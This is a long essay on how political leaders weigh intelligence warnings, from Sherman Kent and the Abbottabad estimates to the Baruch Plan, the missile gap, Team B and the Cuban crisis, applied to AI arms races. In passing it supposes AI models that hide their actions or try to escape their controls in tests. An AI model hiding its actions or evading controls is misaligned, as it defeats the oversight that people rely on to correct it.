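Yarhi-Milo's findings are about enemies, so applying them to AI requires some guesswork, but they suggest that leaders will find it hard to believe in loss of control. Leaders cannot meet a future AI system in person, and a test report on how often a model hid its actions is the kind of abstract, colourless evidence that leaders in her cases passed over. Their vivid impressions will come from other sources, such as their own use of AI. A president who drafts speeches with a chatbot every morning knows it as a useful tool, and may find it hard to connect that tool with the system in the test report.

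Leaders can picture a rival much more easily than other dangers from AI. Intelligence agencies can count a rival's chips and data centres much as they once counted missiles, so a briefing on AI may easily turn into a briefing on China's progress. Analysts could also repeat the circular reasoning of the Cold War by assuming that Beijing wants to win a race, projecting its computing power on that basis, and then treating the projection as evidence that Beijing is racing.

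An AI accident would be vivid, so it might convince a leader whom no report had persuaded. But Carter reacted so strongly to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan partly because he felt that Brezhnev had wronged him personally, and a leader who could blame a rival for an AI accident might also fail to see it as a shared danger.

Meetings could help with the fourth step, winning over the rival leader. A leader judging whether the other side would keep an agreement will probably rely on personal impressions of the other leader. Reagan's experience suggests that these impressions can build trust when the agencies' estimates do not, but Chamberlain's suggests that such trust can be a mistake.

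### What does a "serious possibility" mean?

Even a leader who trusts the analysts may not learn how likely they think a threat is. In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent of the Board of National Estimates what odds the phrase stood for. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the diplomat, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from around 20 percent to 80 percent. No attack came, but that doesn't show which of them was right.

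Kent drew up a table that gave each phrase a range, such as 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, for "probable". Colleagues he called "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent admitted they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

A survey from the same period shows how much writers and readers differed over the odds a phrase conveys. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, State Department and Pentagon. They largely agreed about "probably", with 90 percent of the analysts and 86 percent of the policy officers giving a figure within ten points of their group's most common answer. For "serious possibility", the shares were only 49 and 55 percent, and the main range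 of answers was 25 to 95 percent. Policy officers generally read lower odds into a phrase than analysts did, except for "serious possibility". The survey was informal, and Wark warned that people in the same office might have compared answers.

These differences are large enough to change a decision. In the invented race described earlier, a leader's best choice changed when the estimated chance of catastrophe rose from 2 to 10 percent. A report that calls an AI catastrophe "a real possibility" could lead one government to assume 2 percent and its rival to assume 10, even if both fully believe the report. Translation would add another chance of misunderstanding.

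### Obama and the house in Abbottabad

Numerical estimates can also confuse leaders. In spring 2011, Barack Obama's advisers told him how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts. The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95 percent, the CIA's Michael Morell said 60, most people said about 80, and a few went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

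Friedman and Zeckhauser think Obama should have combined the estimates he heard. If one urn has 40 red marbles in every hundred and another has 80, and you don't know which you are drawing from, your chance of a red marble is 60 percent, the average of the two. If the 80 percent figure is twice as credible, the chance rises to 67 percent. Four of the estimates Obama heard (40, 60, 80 and 95) average 69 percent. One of the lowest came from a team whose job was to argue against the evidence, so it deserved less weight. In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by settling on 50/50, Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

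John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes this reading of Obama's remark. Obama later said that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and Kay thinks he recognised that he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. On that view, "50/50" meant that nobody knew, and an average would have hidden that. Obama ordered the raid anyway, so the difference between 50 and 69 percent probably mattered little.

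Averaging also works only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. Each would go higher on hearing the other's news. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent, which is higher than either analyst's estimate. Something similar could happen with AI if an intelligence agency knows that a foreign laboratory has weak security and a testing institute knows that models like the laboratory's try to escape their controls. If the two report separately, leaders could receive two moderate warnings when the combined evidence would justify an alarming one.

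Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend giving leaders a single estimate and saying how far new information might shift it. Leaders can use the second part to judge whether waiting is worthwhile. If next month's tests could move an estimate from 10 percent to 2 or to 40, leaders have good reason to wait for the results, provided the danger won't materialize before then.

Experiments suggest that officials can use information about how uncertain an assessment is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, found that national security professionals judged risky decisions differently depending on how reliable the evidence was, how widely reasonable people disagreed, and how much the estimate might change. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* compared probabilities stated in numbers with those stated in words, also among national security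 professionals. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when participants made their own estimates, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the worst forecasters.

### Which past case does it resemble?

Leaders compare unfamiliar situations with ones they remember. In *Analogies at War* (1992), political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how Lyndon Johnson's administration decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Most of Johnson's advisers thought of Korea, where American troops had driven back a communist invasion from the north. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, and predicted that the Americans would fail too.

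Khong argued that analogies helped shape Johnson's Vietnam policy, rather than only justifying it afterwards. He said Johnson's advisers used the same analogies in private as in public, and that Korea helps to explain the particular option they chose. China had entered the Korean War when American forces approached its border, so Johnson wanted enough force to stop North Vietnam but not enough to bring China in.

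Analogies affected the Abbottabad estimates as well. Morell's work on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons nine years earlier made him cautious about drawing conclusions from partial evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that his memory of Iraq might have been irrelevant or a healthy correction. Officials may likewise judge a warning about AI by the past failure they remember, dismissing it as another exaggeration if they think of Iraq, or fearing that the government will miss another danger if they think of the attacks of September 2001.

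AI is most often compared to nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend the analogy, arguing that the stakes are comparable and that no other case offers such a long record of hostile superpowers negotiating verifiable limits. They acknowledge that AI differs in important ways, since private companies lead its development, it is digital and needs less physical infrastructure than a weapons programme, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Even without those differences, leaders could accept the analogy and still disagree about what to do. One leader might think of the arms control treaties of the 1970s and seek similar limits, while another might think of the Manhattan Project and try to build advanced AI first.

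### Political pressure

Leaders sometimes try to change an assessment they don't want to believe. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) argues that leaders can usually ignore intelligence they dislike, but have more reason to interfere once they have publicly committed to a disputed policy, because they then need the agencies' authority to win over critics. President Johnson could disregard analysts' doubts about Vietnam in 1964. By 1967 he was defending an unpopular war and claiming progress, and the CIA gave way to the military's lower count of enemy forces.

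Political pressure is hard to separate from honest error. Rovner attributes much of the failure of the Iraq assessments to political pressure, while Jervis puts more weight on prior beliefs. He argues that analysts read thin evidence as confirmation because they found it so plausible that Saddam Hussein would pursue weapons of mass destruction. Both explanations may be partly correct, since analysts who already believe something need little pressure to state it more firmly.

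If Rovner is right, leaders are more likely to consider an AI warning fairly when it arrives before they have publicly committed to a policy. A president who has promised voters victory in an AI race, and whose critics want restraint, has a motive to soften reports of a shared danger, just as one who has staked their reputation on a treaty has a motive to play down evidence that the rival is cheating.

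### Experts inside government

Peter Haas, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, described a slower way for warnings to gain acceptance. In a 1992 article, he used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, and what governments should do. When leaders are unsure about a problem, they turn to these experts for advice. Some of the experts take official posts, and their view gradually becomes the government's own. If the network crosses borders, rival governments may come to understand a danger in similar terms.

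Emanuel Adler applied this idea to nuclear weapons in the same year. He traced the theory of arms control to a fairly small group of American strategists and scientists, who argued that even enemies could agree on measures to make war less likely. Members of the group brought the idea into the Kennedy administration, and it also won support in Moscow through years of meetings and negotiations. Adler argued that the strategists gave both governments a shared way of thinking about the danger before there was a treaty.

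A sceptic can object that leaders choose their experts. If a president appoints arms controllers out of an existing desire for arms control, those experts have less influence than they seem to. The theory also works best when experts agree, and AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A leader who doesn't want to believe a warning can easily find a qualified person who rejects it. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers and arms control specialists to work together on verification. This would create something like the network Haas had in mind, but it could take years to gain influence.

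### Is better information enough?

*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019), a study of 954 Danish politicians, found that politicians misread evidence that contradicted their views, and that their prior attitudes influenced their reading more when they were given more evidence. The researchers had expected the misreading, but they had also expected more evidence to correct it. Scientists and officials often make a similar assumption, that leaders would act if someone gave them better evidence.

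Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found more encouraging results in *How Research Affects Policy*, which reports experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the findings of policy research and revised their beliefs after learning them. Telling mayors that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes raised the chance that a municipality adopted such letters by 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that information alone can change what politicians do. But this was close to the easiest possible case, because the letters were cheap, they benefited the mayor's own town, and the benefit didn't depend on a rival sending letters too.

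British reports in 1938–39 led most of the Cabinet to doubt that Hitler's aims were limited, months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia made it obvious that they were not. The reports were persuasive partly because they dealt with what Hitler was planning rather than how many aircraft he had. Halifax was impressed that they agreed with one another, and he was ready to be persuaded because he had begun to lose faith in Hitler during the Sudeten crisis in September 1938. Chamberlain, whose opinion counted most, held out until German troops entered Prague in March 1939.

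## When did warnings feed an arms race instead of preventing one?

Unlike Chamberlain, Harry Truman already believed the danger was real. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that there was no adequate defence against them, and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. In January 1950, he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb.

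### The scientists and Stimson

The first warnings about the atomic bomb came before one had been built. In August 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Franklin Roosevelt to argue for international control of atomic energy, and left thinking he had made an impact. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he had only made Roosevelt think that Bohr might be a security risk.

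In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a similar warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb. It estimated that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

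Franck and colleagues saw the bomb as a shared danger. They wrote that Russia too would shudder at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad in an instant, so only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. Because a surprise attack on Japan might destroy that trust, they wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. But even their warning, the most cooperative of its time, included advice on how to win a race. They told readers who thought international control was hopeless that, if a race was inevitable, the United States should put off even a demonstration to increase its lead before anyone else started.

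Military censors inked over parts of the report, and historians have found no evidence that Truman read it before the bombs fell on Japan. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, could hand Truman his warning in person. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he argued that unless the Soviets were invited in as partners, they would begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He admitted that approaching them early might help them build a bomb slightly sooner, but he thought it riskier to negotiate with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because the Soviets would then get the bomb anyway and trust nobody.

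Stimson suggested that the United States offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The United States would also lock away its existing bombs if all three countries agreed that none would use a bomb without the others' consent. He wanted Truman to propose this directly to Moscow because he expected a conference of many nations to produce only loose debate.

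Truman told Stimson that he agreed with this approach. The cabinet discussed it on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, but according to the Department of Energy, the discussion turned to whether to share information about the bomb, which was not the core of Stimson's proposal. The navy secretary, James Forrestal, called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, some 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Stimson's successor, Patterson, backed him in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. The secretary of state, James Byrnes, instead saw the bomb as a way to make the Soviets more amenable, but it did not have that effect. At a tense moment in London, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side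 pocket. Byrnes came home disillusioned and told colleagues he would urge Truman to procrastinate.

Much of the confusion came from the idea that there was a single atomic secret without which the Soviets could not build a bomb. Scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was public, with little effect. Officials in Washington believed the bomb was terrible, but many saw little reason to hurry because they thought the Soviet Union was too backward to catch up soon. Zaidi and Dafoe quote General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, comparing Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Yet according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, two of the government's own scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that the American lead would last no more than three or four years.

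### From the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a board of five consultants spent seven weeks looking for a workable form of international control. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. National governments and private researchers would keep the harmless activities. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the technical work, thought that an agency with only police powers would soon know too little to recognise a threat. Under the plan, a government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

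The proposal became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the chairmen of the committee and the board behind it. One weakness was that it relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel so that the fuel would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this highly speculative, and it never became a practical safeguard. The transition was also lopsided. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, and Dean Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan set no date for the country to stop making bombs. The committee estimated that the first disclosures could shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

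Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change concerned enforcement. The original plan had left the subject out to avoid suggesting distrust of Moscow. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto.

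Acheson thought the fight over the veto was pointless because the United Nations would break down anyway if a great power broke the treaty. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected to the order of the steps. He told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium. The plan required Moscow to show both at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to continue the game.

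Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterward. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

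### Could Stalin have accepted any plan?

Most of the evidence suggests that Baruch could not have won Stalin's agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. In the Carnegie Endowment's view (2005), Stalin was not about to accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each perhaps sufficient. One of them would have defeated even a friendlier proposal, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

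The first argument on the other side is that nobody tried Stimson's direct approach. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". According to cables from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a Soviet proposal on 9 November 1946 for permanent international control of atomic energy, with special inspection bodies.

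These cables are weaker evidence than they look. A few weeks earlier, a Soviet scientific adviser had complained that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification, so Stalin may only have wanted to look more reasonable. The inspectors would also have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." A leader who expects his rival to keep the bomb will want one in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so Gromyko's remark does not show what Stalin would have done if he had trusted Truman to give up the bomb.

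Stalin probably would have refused whatever Washington offered in 1946, but Washington was not fully committed to cooperation either. Truman wanted international control if it came without a serious sacrifice, while many of his officials wanted the bomb as protection against the large Soviet army in Europe. So the third step, in which the leader comes to prefer cooperation, was only half complete, and the fourth, in which the rival does too, almost certainly failed. That left the two governments little chance of agreeing on terms that both could verify.

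### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 started a new argument in Washington over a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission put the question to Truman in a report published in the Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The Commission told him that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

The General Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October 1949 and advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Six of them signed an opinion that the dangers to mankind would "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (quoted in Milestone Documents, *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). They hoped that American restraint would set an example, and added that if the Soviets built the weapon anyway, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be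 enough to retaliate.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought it highly probable that one country's instruments could detect another's test from a distance, so the pledge would not need inspectors on Soviet soil. Their proposal was more modest than Baruch's and easier to check.

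Truman never made the offer. On 31 January 1950 he met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes. By their accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He seems not to have asked at the meeting whether the Soviets would hold back if he did. The British officer who planned a railway on the Persian border in 1903 had left out the same possibility.

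Truman had received a plain warning of the danger from some of the best physicists alive, so the failure came at the third step. He may still have been right about Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in 1953 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1955.

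At the 1954 hearing that ended in the loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance, the government's lawyer used his earlier advice against him, asking about the sentence that said a super bomb should never be produced. In the exchange, printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the committee had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Other advisers must have seen that exaggerating a Soviet threat might be safer than recommending restraint.

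### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. A month later, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret report on how to survive a nuclear war. The Gaither Report, named after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It called for about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters, and for increasing the first American force of long-range missiles from the planned 80 to 600.

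In the report's timetable of coming threats, the panel also predicted a shared danger, an endless series of technical moves and countermoves between the two countries. It wrote that this made it important to keep seeking a dependable agreement to limit arms. But when the report's main findings leaked to the *Washington Post* that December, the public debate was about the Soviet lead.

Eisenhower doubted the most alarming claims, partly because he had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes. He rejected most of the spending but could not explain why in public without revealing the flights. Meanwhile, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

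American estimates of the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles changed quickly once reconnaissance satellites began sending back photographs in August 1960:

| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 expected by about 1960, 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 expected by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

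The missile gap favoured the Americans. Historians now think the Soviets had about four intercontinental missiles, while the United States already had several dozen, plus dozens of other missiles on submarines.

Analysts made the early estimates by assuming that Moscow wanted as many missiles as possible and guessing how many Soviet factories could produce. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, consistently gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

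Correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up. Kennedy had already increased missile production in the spring of 1961, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes these numbers mainly to domestic politics, including Kennedy's campaign promises and his bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. In a 1967 speech, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said instead that Washington had built for the worst case because it could not be sure what Moscow planned, and that with better information it would not have needed so large an arsenal. The false alarm of the 1950s helped to create a real Soviet threat, because the Soviets responded with a build-up of their own and had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans by about 1970.

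The Soviets might have built those missiles anyway, especially after their retreat over Cuba in 1962, but that would not make the 1957 warning any more accurate. Neither the warning nor its correction moved the two governments towards limiting missiles. Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted a ban on nuclear tests, and Kennedy signed a partial one in 1963, but that treaty did not limit how many missiles either country could build.

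### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics were accusing the CIA of the opposite error. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had shown that American estimates in the 1960s were often too low, because analysts had not expected the Soviets to keep building for so long. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment in which three panels of outsiders would see the agencies' secret evidence and write their own assessments, to compare with the next National Intelligence Estimate. Two panels dealt with Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives and was chaired by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither Report.

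Pipes's panel argued that CIA analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about them as Americans did. The panel believed that Moscow did not accept that nuclear war would be suicidal for both sides, was building forces to fight and win one, and saw arms control as a way to gain an advantage. The criticism was partly fair, since Yarhi-Milo's research also suggests that the agencies paid too much attention to what they could count. But the panel was even less willing than the agencies to let evidence change its mind. When it found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that they might have deployed one that the Americans had failed to notice.

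Many of the panel's specific claims were wrong. It projected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the true number was about 235. The CIA concluded in 1983 that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since about 1976, when the panel was describing a relentless build-up. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet thinking, and documents from former Warsaw Pact countries do show that their generals planned to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. The Soviets were also running a vast secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty. But generals can prepare for a war that their political leaders don't intend to start. In the following years, the official Estimates also overstated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their forces.

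The panel's makeup helps explain its conclusions. Its members were chosen because they already took a more pessimistic view of Moscow than the CIA did, and there was no panel of people who took a more optimistic one. The Senate's intelligence committee criticised this imbalance in 1978.

The findings appeared in the press before Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977, and helped the campaign against his arms control policy. Nitze and Pipes were leading members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group founded in November 1976 that argued against détente, the relaxation of tension with Moscow. The Senate confirmed Carter's nominee for chief arms negotiator, Paul Warnke, by 58 votes to 40, well short of the two-thirds majority that a treaty would need. Carter signed the SALT II treaty limiting long-range weapons in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that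 December, he asked the Senate to put off its vote.

Team B made it harder to get the treaty through the Senate by giving opponents an assessment, based on secret evidence, that they could cite against the president's. It was not clearly decisive, because the Senate might well have rejected the treaty over Afghanistan alone. Nor did it prevent an agreement between the two leaders. Carter and Brezhnev had agreed on terms, so all five steps had succeeded, at least in the executive branch.

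### Why did leaders hear more about the rival?

In 1945, 1949, 1957 and 1976, the Soviet threat made a stronger impression on officials than the danger to everyone. Scientists wrote mainly about the shared danger in 1945 and 1949, but the officials who read them asked about the Soviets. The 1957 and 1976 assessments were already mainly about Soviet power.

Warnings about a rival probably fed arms races partly because a leader can respond to a rival alone. The Gaither panel told Eisenhower how many missiles to buy and what they would cost, which he could put in a budget. Nobody could give Truman a similar plan for a shared danger, because every step needed Stalin's agreement. Manufacturers, armed services and members of Congress could also benefit from more missiles, but few of them would gain from an Atomic Development Authority.

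A leader who cooperates because of an exaggerated shared danger gives up some weapons the country could have had. But if a leader builds weapons because of an exaggerated rival threat, the rival may respond, which makes the original warning appear to have been right and the mistake hard to learn from.

A race followed in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often warnings have that effect. They also do not show that assessments of rivals are useless. Officials who underestimated the Soviet bomb programme in 1945 also made a serious mistake, because their confidence in a long monopoly gave them a reason to put off negotiating.

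### How well does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Besides the differences Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge, critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology and that there is nothing like the agreement about nuclear danger that followed Hiroshima. Most of the scholars reviewed do not consider AI competition as a whole an arms race, but they see a risk of one in military AI.

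Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history gives scholars a vocabulary for deterrence, examples of what failed, and evidence that governments can take radical proposals seriously. This is a reasonable defence of studying the cases but a weaker defence of using them to make predictions. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch episode is close to a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

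Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons would make an AI race harder to stop. Once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so even a nervous leader can eventually stop building. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Accidents with AI are also harder to picture than a ruined city, and may not happen until after governments have had to decide. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers understood each other better than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests conflicted less, though the second judgement looks less secure now.

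The dispute over who would go first probably applies well to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, conclude that an AI agreement which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals, as the Baruch Plan did to Moscow. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An American offer to freeze AI development while the United States was ahead could meet the objection Wallace made in 1946.

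Overconfidence in a technological lead could also recur. Toby Ord, another researcher in the review, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary security. He concludes that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind, so it should not leave safety research until just before it builds a powerful system.

Of these cases, the missile gap may be the least likely to end well if repeated with AI. Satellites could correct the 1961 estimates because missile launchers are large and stay in one place. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviewed, thinks governments could make AI manageable to verify by tracking the specialised chips it needs. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and someone who steals a trained model can copy it. Even with an accurate count of a rival's chips, a president would not know how capable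 the rival's best model was, so an exaggerated estimate could last much longer than the missile gap did.

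## Did coming close to nuclear war make leaders cooperate?

Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy all received warnings about nuclear war and went on building weapons. In the last week of October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to consider whether war would start within days. Over the next ten months they reached two agreements on nuclear dangers, after years of talks that had produced none. Some people who expect governments to ignore reports about AI conclude from this that leaders will limit the technology only after a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten them but small enough to survive.

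### The letters over Cuba

The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October 1962. Eight days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, he wrote that his greatest concern in their exchanges had been that Moscow might misjudge the "will and determination of the United States". At this point he still thought the problem was that Moscow did not fear the United States enough.

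Within days, Khrushchev and Kennedy were writing about a danger they shared. On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev credited Kennedy with some understanding of the situation and a sense of responsibility, and compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would become impossible to untie if both sides kept pulling. The next day he welcomed steps to keep Soviet and American ships apart and so avoid "irreparable and fatal consequences". He asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey, and added that a settlement could make it easier to agree on a nuclear test ban. Kennedy replied that evening that work on the Cuban bases had to stop first. In return he offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October and thanked Kennedy for his "sense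 of proportion".

Both leaders had also learned that their own forces could start a war without their orders. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even.

Kennedy might have put the odds of war higher if he had known more. His defence secretary told him that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet "technicians" in Cuba, according to *Document Friday* (2010), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. There were actually 43,000 armed troops. Some were within fifteen miles of the American base at Guantanamo Bay, with nuclear cruise missiles that could have destroyed it in minutes.

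### The hotline and the test ban

A messenger delivered Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 in the afternoon, local time. The embassy had to translate it and send it by telegram, and the full text only reached Washington that evening, many hours later. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was having his messages read out on the radio to save time. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, an inexpensive direct teleprinter link between the capitals. The hotline is the easiest effect of the crisis to trace, because it addressed a problem both sides had just experienced.

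A nuclear test ban was harder to agree on. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) recounts that within two months of the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all". He offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Americans wanted eight to ten, and later seven, because their instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Only the last of the five steps was missing, because the two sides could not agree on how to check a ban.

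In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said the American and Soviet alliances had a "mutually deep interest" in halting the arms race, and announced talks in Moscow aimed at a ban on all nuclear tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The speech, *American University Commencement* (1963), also includes his promise not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. An Ohio newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue", but Khrushchev told the diplomat Averell Harriman that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

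In early July Khrushchev offered a partial test ban, and on 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had made a similar point about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

### How much of this was due to Cuba?

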